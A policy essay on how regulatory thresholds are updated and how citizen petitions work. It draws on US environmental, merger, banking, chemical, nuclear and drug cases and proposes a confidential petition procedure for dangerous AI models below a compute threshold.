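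### Air quality: a deadline that people can enforce

Since 1980, the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for common air pollutants at least every five years, but it lets the agency set the limits. A standing committee of seven scientific advisers recommends changes, and the EPA has to explain any important departure from their advice.

The EPA has usually missed the deadline. Its main decisions on particles, which include soot and dust, show how long the reviews took:

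| Decision | Years since the last one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16 | Switched from all suspended particles to those below 10 micrometres |
| 1997 | 10 | Added a yearly limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre for particles below 2.5 micrometres |
| 2006 | 9 | Kept the yearly limit but tightened the daily one |
| 2012 | 6 | Lowered the yearly limit to 12 |
| 2020 | 8 | Kept it at 12 |
| 2024 | 3 | Lowered it to 9 |

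Only the last decision came within five years, and in it a new administration reconsidered the previous decision. The EPA took longer to update its limit for lead, which it set in 1978 and didn't change until 2008, when it cut the limit tenfold.

The Act lets citizens sue the EPA for missing a mandatory deadline. Lawsuits led to court-enforced dates for the 2008 lead decision and the 1997 and 2012 particle decisions. A judge in such a case can make the agency decide but can't choose the limit. Courts can also review the decision afterwards. In 2009 an appeals court sent the 2006 yearly particle limit back to the EPA because the agency had not adequately explained why it kept the limit at 15 when its advisers wanted a lower one.

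The EPA could also change what it measured without a new statute, as it did when it switched to smaller particles. It could loosen limits too, as in 1979, when it raised the hourly limit for ozone from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, though it has since made the ozone standard stricter. Politics has affected the advisory committee. In 2018 the agency disbanded a panel that helped the committee review particle research, and in 2021 a new head of the agency dismissed all seven committee members.

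### Mergers: a formula without judgement

American companies have to notify the government before a large merger. Congress set the basic threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for 24 years, while prices roughly tripled. It then raised the figure to $50 million from 2001 and required yearly indexing from 2005:

T = $50 million × (latest GNP ÷ GNP in fiscal year 2003)

GNP, or gross national product, is the yearly income of the country's residents and companies. The Federal Trade Commission calculates the threshold and publishes it each January. The threshold fell slightly in 2010 and 2021, after recessions, and reached $133.9 million in 2026. None of these changes required company lobbying or a court order.

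The formula keeps the threshold steady relative to the economy, but that doesn't show $50 million was the right starting point. The number of reported mergers fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, partly because a merger boom had ended. The economist Thomas Wollmann later found that mergers between competitors became more common among the deals that the 2001 increase had exempted, a change regulators could not have seen from the notifications alone.

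### Banks: Congress changes the number itself

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress didn't index this threshold, and the Federal Reserve couldn't raise it for the most important requirements, such as capital and stress tests. Medium-sized banks complained that rules meant for the largest banks were costing them too much.

In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve keep or restore stricter rules for banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 the Fed used this discretion mostly to relax them. Silicon Valley Bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and more than $200 billion three years later. It failed in March 2023, and Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months, all three with assets below $250 billion.

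The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023, partly blamed the looser rules and the less assertive supervision that came with them. The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could quickly turn into cash. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors a clear warning.

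Others, including Barney Frank, who co-wrote the 2010 act and later joined Signature's board, deny that the threshold mattered. Silicon Valley Bank's managers had neglected the ordinary risk of rising interest rates, and its supervisors already knew of serious weaknesses. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, which a somewhat larger reserve would hardly have covered. The higher threshold probably removed a warning without being the main cause of the failures.

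### How far does this carry over to AI?

AI thresholds go out of date much faster. The merger threshold has grown by about 4.5% a year, so updating it a year late does little damage. The export limit roughly doubled each year, and at that rate the pause from 1996 to 1999 would have left it out of date by a factor of about 11. If AI training efficiency triples each year, the standard rate, the same pause would leave a threshold off by a factor of 47. A five-year review like the EPA's would be far too slow even if the agency always met its deadline.

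Indexing is also harder because nobody publishes an official figure for training efficiency or for the largest training run, as government statisticians do for GNP. A formula would suit a dollar threshold, which could at least follow inflation or the price of chips.

The weaker link between training compute and harm is a bigger problem. The EPA can compare decades of pollution measurements with records of illness and death. Export officials had a list of military applications and the computer speed each one needed, although they made poor use of it. Nobody has a similar list of the training compute needed for each dangerous AI ability, and efficiency gains would soon make one obsolete. If an AI law required an account of every harmful use before each change, the agency might never finish the account, or might write one as thin as the export justifications. The sample tests of a two-sided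 review would be more realistic.

The histories also suggest that whoever can force a decision tends to get the threshold moved in their favour. Computer makers and banks pressed for higher limits and got them. Health and environmental groups could take the EPA to court, and most of the particle and lead limits became stricter. Four cases are too few to prove this, and the EPA also had growing evidence of harm at low concentrations. But AI developers have at least as much reason to lobby as computer makers had.

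The FRONTIER Act resembles the export controls more than the Clean Air Act because it allows thresholds only to be raised and requires the reasons to be published. The departments ignored GAO's recommendations through several increases, which shows how little a duty to give reasons can achieve when nobody enforces it. The bill's 180-day wait is three times as long as the one Congress settled on for computers in 2000.

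## What can a citizen petition make an agency do?

Health and environmental groups could make the EPA review its air quality limits because the Clean Air Act set a deadline and let them sue when the agency missed it. Most statutes don't set a deadline or allow such suits, but people can still file a citizen petition, a formal request that an agency make, change or repeal a rule or take some other action. Nearly every US federal agency has to accept these petitions. Petitioners are entitled to an answer, but it may take years and is usually no.

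### How an ordinary petition works

The general right to petition comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the basic statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Section 553(e) lets any "interested person" petition for the "issuance, amendment, or repeal of a rule" (U.S. Code, 2014). Companies, charities and individuals can all use it, and the Act doesn't require a particular form or amount of evidence.

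Section 555(b) requires the agency to deal with the petition "within a reasonable time". If the agency grants it, it begins an ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, with the usual delay, which may produce a different rule from the one the petitioner wanted, or none. If the agency refuses, section 555(e) requires it to tell the petitioner promptly and to state its reasons briefly. It can leave out the reasons if they are obvious or if it is repeating an earlier refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* calls the procedure potentially efficient and "arguably underused".

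A petition's main advantage over a letter or a phone call is that it can lead to a court case. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters, 2019) explains that courts generally can't review an agency's failure to take up a problem, but they can review its decision to reject a petition about that problem. Courts can also order an agency to answer a petition it has ignored, although they regard this as an extraordinary remedy. In 2015 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to answer a petition for a ban on chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that researchers have linked to brain damage in children. The agency had delayed its decision for nearly nine years, and it denied the petition in 2017.

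A court that reviews a refusal decides only whether the agency acted arbitrarily or misread the law, not whether the petitioner was right. Savitz (2025), in *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight*, points out that even a petitioner who wins gets only a new rulemaking, which the agency controls.

The petitioner must also have standing to sue, which means showing a concrete injury that the agency's refusal helps to cause and that a court could help to remedy. Anyone can file a petition, but many petitioners can't show such an injury. Savitz thinks courts misapply this requirement in petition cases and so block people from using a right the APA expressly gives them.

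### Ten years from petition to rule

The best-known petition led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new cars that the agency judged could reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. Nineteen private organisations petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases under this provision.

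| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, 1999 | The organisations file their petition |
| January 2001 | The EPA asks for public comments and receives more than 50,000 in five months |
| September 8, 2003 | The EPA denies the petition |
| October 23, 2003 | States, cities and environmental groups sue |
| July 2005 | An appeals court rules for the EPA |
| April 2, 2007 | The Supreme Court rules against the EPA, 5–4 |
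| December 2009 | The EPA finds that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare |
| Spring 2010 | The EPA issues its first greenhouse gas standards for cars |

The EPA gave two reasons for refusing. It said that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over greenhouse gases, and that using such a power would be unwise anyway. It argued that scientists had not "unequivocally established" that the gases were warming the planet, and that the president preferred research and voluntary programmes. It also worried that regulating American cars might weaken the president's position in climate talks with developing countries.

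The Supreme Court first had to decide whether anyone had standing to sue. According to *Climate Change in the Courts*, twelve states sued, and ten others took the EPA's side. The Court needed only one petitioner with standing, and it chose Massachusetts, which was losing coastal land to the rising sea. The majority stressed that Massachusetts was a state, not a private individual. Four justices thought that even a state had no standing, so the 19 organisations might well have lost without a state among the petitioners.

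The Court then held that greenhouse gases clearly fit the Act's definition of an air pollutant. It also rejected the EPA's policy reasons. The statute required the agency to judge whether the gases were dangerous, and voluntary programmes and diplomacy were irrelevant to that judgment. If the science was too uncertain for a judgment, the agency had to say so and explain why.

The EPA therefore had to reconsider the petition and base its new answer on the statute. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit threw out the old refusal and sent the petition back to the agency. Neither court ordered the EPA to find that greenhouse gases were dangerous, to regulate them or to decide by a certain date. The agency made the finding under a new president, more than two and a half years after the Supreme Court's ruling. In 2025, under another president, it moved to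 withdraw the finding.

The petitioners could win this much because, under the Clean Air Act, the EPA "shall" set standards once it judges a pollutant dangerous. If the wording had been "may", the agency could probably have defended its refusal by pointing to more urgent work. An ordinary petition can make an agency explain itself, but it can hardly force a rule unless another statute already requires one.

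### What happens to most petitions

Walters collected all 290 rulemaking petitions that three agencies received from 2000 through most of 2016. The agencies regulate consumer products, car safety, and meat and poultry. They answered 175 during that time and granted 63. By the end of the study, 40 of the 290, or about 14%, had led to a final rule. The true success rate is somewhat higher because the agencies had little time to finish work on the later petitions.

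Half of the answers came within 573 days, and the slowest took more than ten years. These figures leave out the 115 petitions that the agencies did not answer during the study. At the standard rate, with efficiency tripling each year, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall almost sixfold in 573 days.

Businesses and their associations filed 59% of the petitions, usually to ask for small changes to existing rules. Public interest groups mostly wanted stricter rules, and often new ones:

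| Petitioner | Share asking for stricter or new rules | Estimated chance of a grant, once answered |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 71% | 20% |
| Public interest groups | 94% | 34% |
| Single businesses | 44% | 34% |
| Industry associations | 42% | 52% |

Individuals were the most likely to get an answer, with a chance of well over 70%, while public interest groups had a chance of less than 50%. The agencies liked technical corrections and requests to relax a rule, whoever made them, and largely ignored ambitious proposals. Businesses did better mainly because they tended to ask for changes the agencies liked, so Walters doesn't think businesses controlled the agencies. Walters concludes that petitions rarely transform regulation, and expects this to continue unless the procedure changes a lot.

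These three agencies may not be typical, and the EPA doesn't publish complete records of its petitions. But one EPA case shows how fast a petition can move when the agency agrees with it. In May 2017 a group of electric utilities asked the EPA to relax its rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. The agency granted the petition four months later, and in July 2018 it issued a final rule that it estimated would save the industry about $30 million a year. By comparison, the greenhouse gas petitioners waited fifteen months before the EPA even asked for comments.

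In *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2014), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reported that few agencies had official procedures for petitions, nearly thirty years after it first studied the matter. Some officials didn't know their own agency's procedure. Most petitions came from sophisticated organisations. Some petitioners complained that agencies were slow to answer, that it was hard to find out a petition's status, and that refusals seldom discussed the petition's substance.

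ACUS recommended that each agency set itself a time limit, such as 6, 12 or 18 months, and explain any delay beyond it. It also said agencies should publish a list of all their petitions and their status, and shouldn't automatically blame a refusal on a lack of resources. This advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but agencies are free to ignore it. ACUS also recognized that every petition takes up staff time, and that an agency has less control over its priorities when it has to deal with whatever arrives.

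### Toxic chemicals: a deadline and a fresh hearing

Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act gives petitioners much stronger rights. Any person may petition the EPA to start making a rule about a dangerous chemical, and the petition must give facts showing why the rule is necessary. The agency has 90 days to grant or deny the petition and must publish its reasons for a denial. If it denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue.

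When a petition asks for a new rule, the court weighs the evidence itself instead of deferring to the agency. The petitioner has to show that the chemical probably poses an unreasonable risk. If they succeed, the judge orders the EPA to start a rulemaking, but may let the agency delay if it lacks the resources and is already dealing with greater risks. A petition to change or repeal an existing rule gets only the usual deferential review. Section 21 would therefore be less useful for updating an outdated threshold in an existing rule than for addressing a danger that no rule covers.

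The fluoride case is the most thorough test of these rights so far. In November 2016 several groups and individuals asked the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water, which many American towns do to prevent tooth decay. They argued that fluoride harms the developing brain. The EPA refused within about three months, and the petitioners sued.

Judge Edward Chen held a first trial in June 2020. He then paused the case to wait for a review of the evidence by the National Toxicology Program, a government research body, and held a second trial in early 2024. That September he ruled that fluoride at the usual level of 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an unreasonable risk. He ordered the EPA to respond with regulation but let the agency choose what kind. Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*, recount that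 the EPA appealed in the last days of the Biden administration and continued the appeal under President Trump.

On May 21, 2026, the Ninth Circuit set aside Chen's decision. According to its ruling in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), American judges must decide cases on the facts the two sides choose to present. Both sides had agreed not to use the toxicology review in the first trial, and after the pause both had asked Chen to decide on the evidence he already had, but he insisted on seeing the review. The Ninth Circuit told him to decide again using only the evidence from the first trial, and to reconsider whether the petitioners have standing.

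*Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls the decision important but narrow, because the judges didn't decide whether fluoride is dangerous. They also left open whether petitioners can normally bring evidence to court that wasn't in their petition. They allowed it here because both sides had introduced such evidence. The decision isn't a binding precedent, so another court could decide differently.

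The groups asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. They objected that the EPA had never complained to Chen about his handling of the evidence, according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling*, by tdefender, a newsletter that campaigns against fluoridation. In August, Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to extend the deadline for seeking review to October 19. The lawyers were still waiting for the Ninth Circuit to clarify what new evidence about standing Chen could consider.

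Section 21 got the petitioners a quick answer, and then a judge who examined the science himself. But nine and a half years after the petition, the May ruling left the EPA under no order to act. If the ruling stands, Chen will have to judge the risk on evidence from 2020, although the government has since published a major review. Restricting the court to old evidence is a serious weakness in any field where the evidence changes quickly. A legislature could fix it by expressly letting the court consider new government studies.

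### Nuclear power: an answer without a court

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a different kind of petition, which asks for action against a particular company. Under section 2.206 of its regulations, anyone may ask it to change, suspend or revoke a licence, for example to shut down a reactor with faulty pumps. The petition must give specific facts. Within a reasonable time, a senior official must either start a proceeding or explain in writing why not. The commissioners may choose to review that decision, but the petitioner has no right to appeal to them.

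A petitioner who asks an agency to enforce the law and is refused can rarely challenge the refusal in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, since the agency has to choose which violations are worth its limited staff and money. Appeals courts have applied this holding to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusals. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, because such refusals are less frequent than decisions not to enforce and more likely to involve questions of law.

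The NRC's inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in the previous four fiscal years. Petitions may still have had some effect, because a company can repair a fault while officials investigate. But an agency that never grants a request and never has to defend its refusals in court has little reason to take petitions seriously.

### Drugs: petitions that win by losing slowly

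Anyone may also petition the FDA to make a rule or to take or refuse some other action, such as approving a drug. The petitioner has to include any unfavourable information they know of. The agency's regulations require it to respond within 180 days, but it can comply by sending a letter to say it hasn't decided yet.

Drug makers used this procedure to delay competitors. When a patent is about to expire, other companies apply to sell cheaper generic copies. The original manufacturer could petition the FDA to demand more tests of the copies, and the agency often held back its approval until it had dealt with the petition. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day, so a short delay could easily pay for the lawyers even if the FDA denied the petition.

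ViroPharma, the maker of the antibiotic Vancocin, first petitioned the FDA against generic versions in 2006, then made dozens of submissions. The FDA rejected the petition in April 2012 and approved three generics the same day. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2017, accusing the company of abusing the process. The courts dismissed the case because the statute the commission relied on covers only violations that are happening or about to happen.

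Congress tried to stop such delays in September 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA may not delay a generic because of a petition unless delay is necessary to protect public health. It must give a final answer within 150 days, a limit Congress cut from 180 in 2012. Petitioners have to certify when they learned of the facts they rely on and who is paying them. The FDA can also reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

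Research suggests that the law didn't discourage weak petitions. Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander found that the FDA denied 81% of brand-name companies' petitions against generics between 2001 and 2010. Carrier and Carl Minniti found that it denied 92% of petitions under section 505(q) between 2011 and 2015. In a study of petitions from 2000 to 2012, Robin Feldman and colleagues found that those that could delay a generic rose from about 10% of all FDA petitions to 20%. Many came in the last year before the generic's approval. That timing looks suspicious, though a high denial rate doesn't prove bad faith.

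The law may have done more to shorten delays than to reduce the number of petitions. The FDA has told Congress that it formally postponed only a few approvals. But Carrier and Minniti found cases in which it approved a generic on the day it denied a petition or soon after, so some petitions may still have delayed approval. By the time of their study, the FDA had never used its power to reject a petition at once, perhaps because officials can seldom prove a company's main purpose.

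The deadline applies only to petitions that could delay a generic, and the FDA complained that it had to answer these before petitions about the safety of drugs already on sale. A legislature that wants to prevent people from using petitions to cause delay should ensure that filing one doesn't hold up other decisions. That was the most valuable part of the 2007 reform, and it doesn't require officials to guess petitioners' motives.

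### Five features that give a petition force

A legislature that adds a petition right to a new law, including one on AI, must decide who may file, what evidence they need, when the agency must answer, whether it must give reasons, and what a court can do about a refusal. Court review matters most. The NRC, for example, must give reasons for refusing a petition, but hardly anyone can challenge them in court. Without a deadline, an agency can put off a lawsuit for years by not answering. A deadline alone tends to produce quick refusals, as the fluoride petitioners found. Letting anyone file is worth much less if few people have standing to sue.

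| Feature | Ordinary petition (APA) | Toxic chemicals (section 21) | FDA petition | NRC enforcement petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any interested person | Any person | Any person | Any person |
| Evidence required | None specified in the Act | Facts showing that the rule is necessary; in court, proof that the risk is probably unreasonable | Full grounds, including known unfavourable information | Specific facts |
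| Deadline | "Reasonable time" | 90 days | 180 days, but an interim reply is enough; a firm 150 days if the petition could delay a generic | "Reasonable time" |
| Duty to give reasons | Brief statement | Published reasons | Written decision | Written reasons |
| Court review of a refusal | Deferential | Fresh hearing for a new rule; deferential for changes to an existing one | Deferential | Almost none |

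## Would citizen petitions catch emerging AI threats?

Several AI laws let the public send in complaints or warnings, but they seldom oblige anyone to answer.

### The model bills

It isn't clear whether the Center for AI Policy's model bills would give the public any special right to make the new agency update its rules. The Center announced each bill with a list of six key provisions, and neither list includes a petition right. Zvi doesn't mention one either, but skips most of the rulemaking procedures, where such a right would normally appear.

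The public would have at least the general right to petition, because Section 6 requires the agency to follow the usual federal rulemaking procedure, which includes that right. Anyone interested could ask the Administrator to lower a compute threshold or replace a saturated benchmark, but the answer might take years.

The bills' other remedies are for companies, which could appeal if the agency refused them a permit; employees, who would have whistleblower protection; and victims, who could sue. Green-Lowe explains that under the 2025 version, a group would need at least $1 billion in tangible damages to sue. A researcher trying to prevent a disaster would have no damages to claim because the disaster would not have happened yet.

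The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, follows the same rulemaking procedure, so people could petition the Under Secretary too. The compute threshold could only go up, though, so the Under Secretary could grant an AI company's petition to raise it but would have to refuse a citizen's petition to lower it, however good the evidence. Citizens could still petition for stricter requirements on developers' safety frameworks, but these wouldn't apply to models below the threshold.

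### Complaints, alerts and super-complaints

The European Union, California and the United Kingdom already have channels for outside warnings:

| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Must the authority answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | A breach of the Act | It must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply |
| EU AI Act, Article 89 | Companies that build products on another company's model | A breach by the model's developer | The Act sets no deadline and doesn't require a decision |
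| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the test for systemic risk | The Commission may investigate but doesn't have to |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | A critical safety incident | No, the state may review the report |
| UK Online Safety Act | Expert organisations that meet set criteria | Significant harm from online services | Yes, with a published response |

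A complaint under Article 85 goes to a national authority, although the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The complaint must also allege a breach, and a developer may well have broken no rule by releasing a dangerous model that is below 10^25 FLOP. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a stronger right, because they can go to court if the regulator doesn't tell them within three months how their complaint is progressing.

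The panel's alerts are better suited to unexpected dangers, because they don't depend on a breach or on training compute. But an outside researcher can't make the panel look at evidence. A Commission official told Soares (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026) that the AI Office would monitor concerns raised by citizens, but the Act doesn't require it to do more.

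California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports but only "may" review those from the public, so officials could lawfully leave every public report unread. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted the same distinction in the bill as it stood in July 2025.

The larger problem is that a report has to be about an incident. A test showing that a model could help someone make a weapon doesn't count, because nothing has happened yet. The incident must also involve a frontier model, so incidents with models below the compute threshold don't count. The July version was a little broader because it would have counted the theft of any foundation model's weights.

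The EU's definition of a serious incident is narrow too, requiring harm such as a death, damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that only the clause on property and the environment could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face breach. Incident reports are useful for learning from accidents, but poor for spotting a danger before anyone is hurt.

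Fewer people can use the British procedure, but complaints that qualify get a published response. The procedure handles super-complaints, which expert organisations make on the public's behalf about widespread problems. Under the Online Safety Act, the organisation must represent users or the public and be independent of the companies it complains about. A complaint about a single company must be particularly important or affect a particularly large number of people. Ofcom, the communications regulator, normally decides whether a complaint qualifies and publishes its response within about four months in total.

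Ofcom can respond to a super-complaint by saying it will do nothing, but the procedure has a good precedent in consumer law. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which banks sold alongside loans. The Office of Fair Trading studied the market, regulators later restricted sales, and the banks paid more than £30 billion in compensation, although that took many years and several court cases. However, the Online Safety Act mainly covers social networks and search engines. An organisation worried about a model that helps people make pathogens could make a super-complaint only if the danger came from a service the Act covers.

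### What AI filings have achieved

In May 2023 Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to regulate deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in campaign advertisements. The commissioners split evenly and didn't take up the petition. Public Citizen filed again in July, asking them to clarify that an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting other candidates covers deliberately deceptive AI content. This time the commissioners invited public comments.

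In September 2024, fourteen months after the second filing, the commissioners declined to make a new rule. They said their legal powers were limited and that they should first learn how campaigns were using AI. Instead, they issued an interpretive rule, a statement of how an agency reads existing law, which confirmed that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. This gave Public Citizen much of the clarification it wanted, less than two months before a presidential election. The commission lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and could no longer make rules.

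Regulators acted much faster after a scandal. On January 21, 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a fake version of President Biden's voice. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission declared that the existing law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. The commission had already opened an inquiry into the subject, which helped it act quickly.

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, asked a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. Because this was a request for enforcement, the FTC didn't have to answer it, and a court was unlikely to review a refusal. In July newspapers reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records, mainly about data security and false statements that could damage people's reputations.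 The FTC didn't say whether the complaint had prompted the demand. No finding from the investigation is publicly known, and OpenAI released an improved GPT-4 in November 2023.

Later filings have mostly been about harm to ordinary users. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer. That June the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists. Three months later, the FTC ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots, again without citing the complaint as the reason.

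Soares describes a more general appeal from July 2026, in which researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers over AI developers "with confidence and resolve". Because it was an open letter, the Commission did not have to reply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about a month later, but it may have been planning to send them anyway.

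These filings probably helped put subjects on the agencies' agendas, but none is known to have changed which AI models a safety law covers.

### A petition about a model below the threshold

Upstart, the invented start-up model from the earlier comparison, took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is dangerous. Suppose a university researcher suspects this and recruits 40 volunteers with no training in biology. Half use Upstart and half use a search engine to plan a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as making a pathogen. Experts judge 12 of the 20 plans made with Upstart workable, but only 2 of the 20 made with the search engine. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 450 experiments. A written plan doesn't prove that its author could carry it out, but the result is worth investigating.

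No existing channel would require anyone to take that look. A legislature could create one that does, and the rest of this example outlines how.

The researcher files a two-part petition with the federal office that tests AI models. A short public notice gives the type of danger and the action requested, without naming the model. A sealed annex contains the model's name, the questions, the answers and the expert scores. Only a few officials with security clearance can open the annex. They give the developer enough of it to repeat the test, because the developer can fix the model fastest.

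Agencies ordinarily handle petitions far too openly for this. According to the EPA's *Petitions*, the agency posts information about the requests it receives, and the U.S. Code's *Citizens' petitions* (2012) lets the agency's head hold a public hearing on a petition about toxic chemicals. The new law would have to keep hearings closed and exempt the annex from freedom of information requests. California already exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law.

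An office that can keep petitions secret can also ignore them without outsiders noticing, so a second body should know that each one exists. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports under that bill. For a petition like this one, the attorneys general should get only the public notice, since fifty copies of the annex would be hard to protect. The inspector general of the office handling the petition could have access to the whole file.

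The statute would then set a timetable:

| Day | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher files the notice and the annex |
| 3 | The office confirms receipt and checks for immediate danger |
| 10 | The developer receives the details and can respond |
| 45 | The office finishes repeating the researcher's test |
| 60 | The office grants or refuses the petition, with full reasons in the sealed file and a public summary |
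| 61 | If the office hasn't decided, the researcher can sue |
| 150 | If the office granted the petition, it decides whether to propose a new threshold or test for all models |

The first deadline is 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would give developers the same time to report an incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. Sixty days is short for a government office, but at the standard rate of efficiency gains, the compute needed for Upstart's ability would fall by only about a sixth in that time.

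The law would prevent hasty refusals by barring the office from rejecting a petition until it had repeated the test or explained in writing why the test was worthless. This duty matters more than the exact number of days.

If the office grants the petition, the law covers Upstart for 180 days, whatever its training compute, and for longer only if the office confirms the coverage. Upstart's developer has to assess the danger, report on it and add safeguards, and can ask for a prompt hearing. Penalties would need some thought, because the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day would use up the start-up's yearly research budget in 50 days.

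If the office misses its deadline, a judge should be able to order a decision within two weeks, which requires no knowledge of biology. If the office refuses the petition, the judge should be able to decide afresh whether Upstart gives the help that the researcher claims. To do so, the judge could read the annex in private, consider newer studies and ask an expert from a national laboratory to repeat the test. A court needed years to judge the science of fluoride, but the factual question here is narrow and an expert can rerun the experiment in weeks.

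The judge should defer more to the office when choosing a remedy. The judge could order the office to bring Upstart under the law temporarily or to begin a rulemaking, but couldn't set a new compute threshold or take the model off the market.

The researcher might still lack standing, since Upstart hasn't harmed them. Congress can't waive this requirement, but creating a right to information might help petitioners meet it. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they had been denied information that a statute entitled them to. If the AI law gave petitioners a right to the public summary, a researcher who never received one might have standing to demand it. That argument might not work against a reasoned refusal, so the law should also let state attorneys general sue.

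Petitions may have some effect even when petitioners cannot challenge the agency's response in court. Hammond and Markell (2013) studied petitions asking the EPA to withdraw a state's authority to run environmental programmes. Dissatisfied petitioners generally had little recourse to the courts, but their petitions could still prompt various responses from the agency. Hammond and Markell argue that a well-designed procedure can make an agency's decisions more legitimate without relying on judges. For that reason, the repeated test, the written reasons and the inspector general's access would be worth having even if every lawsuit failed.

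### Who would file, and how many?

Outsiders can't test models they don't have access to, which is the obvious weakness of this design. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so no university researcher could have petitioned about the model beforehand.

Employees and contractors could fill part of this gap if the law let them petition confidentially. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have stopped large developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assessed their risks. The enacted law protects only employees who work on critical safety risks. The office could also accept weaker evidence about an unreleased model, such as an internal email, and then use its powers to demand access.

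The objection is weaker for released models below the threshold. No law requires anyone to test these models, and developers often publish the weights, so a university can examine the model about as well as its developer can. Petitions would be most useful for these models.

The office might also receive too many petitions. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used a computer program to submit 7.7 million of them. Today's language models could make each fake petition different and plausible.

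Balla (2024), in *Technology and Public Commenting*, describes a bill in Congress that would have required agencies to try to identify comments written by computers and allowed them to post one example from a mass campaign instead of every copy. Balla supports sorting comments this way but points out that agencies must respond to a comment's substance whoever submitted it.

Petitions are more vulnerable than comments because each one would set a deadline for the office. If an official needed two hours to check each of 10,000 machine-written petitions, the work would occupy about 11 people for a year. That is more than a quarter of the AI Office's safety team, which Soares reports has 38 people. The office would miss its deadlines, and each missed deadline could lead to a lawsuit.

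The office should allow machine-written petitions, because an AI system may well find a real danger and officials can't reliably tell who wrote a text. But it should require petitioners to supply a test that it can rerun automatically. Petitions without one would go into an ordinary inbox with no deadline. The office could also answer all petitions about the same model and danger together, and require each petitioner to prove their identity. The test requirement would exclude some worried citizens who can't run an experiment, but they could take their concerns to an approved organisation, as in the British system.

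Companies would use the procedure too. In May 2025, according to the EPA, a coalition of chemical companies used the citizens' petition in the toxic chemicals law to ask for changes to the reporting rules that applied to them. An AI developer could also file a petition against a smaller rival to burden it with investigations or scare away its customers.

A rival's evidence can still be true, and competitors have the money and skill to test each other's models. The EU gave complaint rights to companies that build on other companies' models. The office can limit abuse by requiring petitioners to disclose who is paying them and by punishing those who knowingly submit false results. In this design, filing a petition doesn't restrict the model, so a rival gains nothing until the office has repeated the test itself.

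### When a warning spreads the danger

A petition can help an attacker, because its annex might contain working instructions for a weapon. A collection of such annexes would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The office should keep the annexes on computers without an internet connection and ask petitioners to use harmless stand-in tasks wherever possible, as the researcher did with Upstart.

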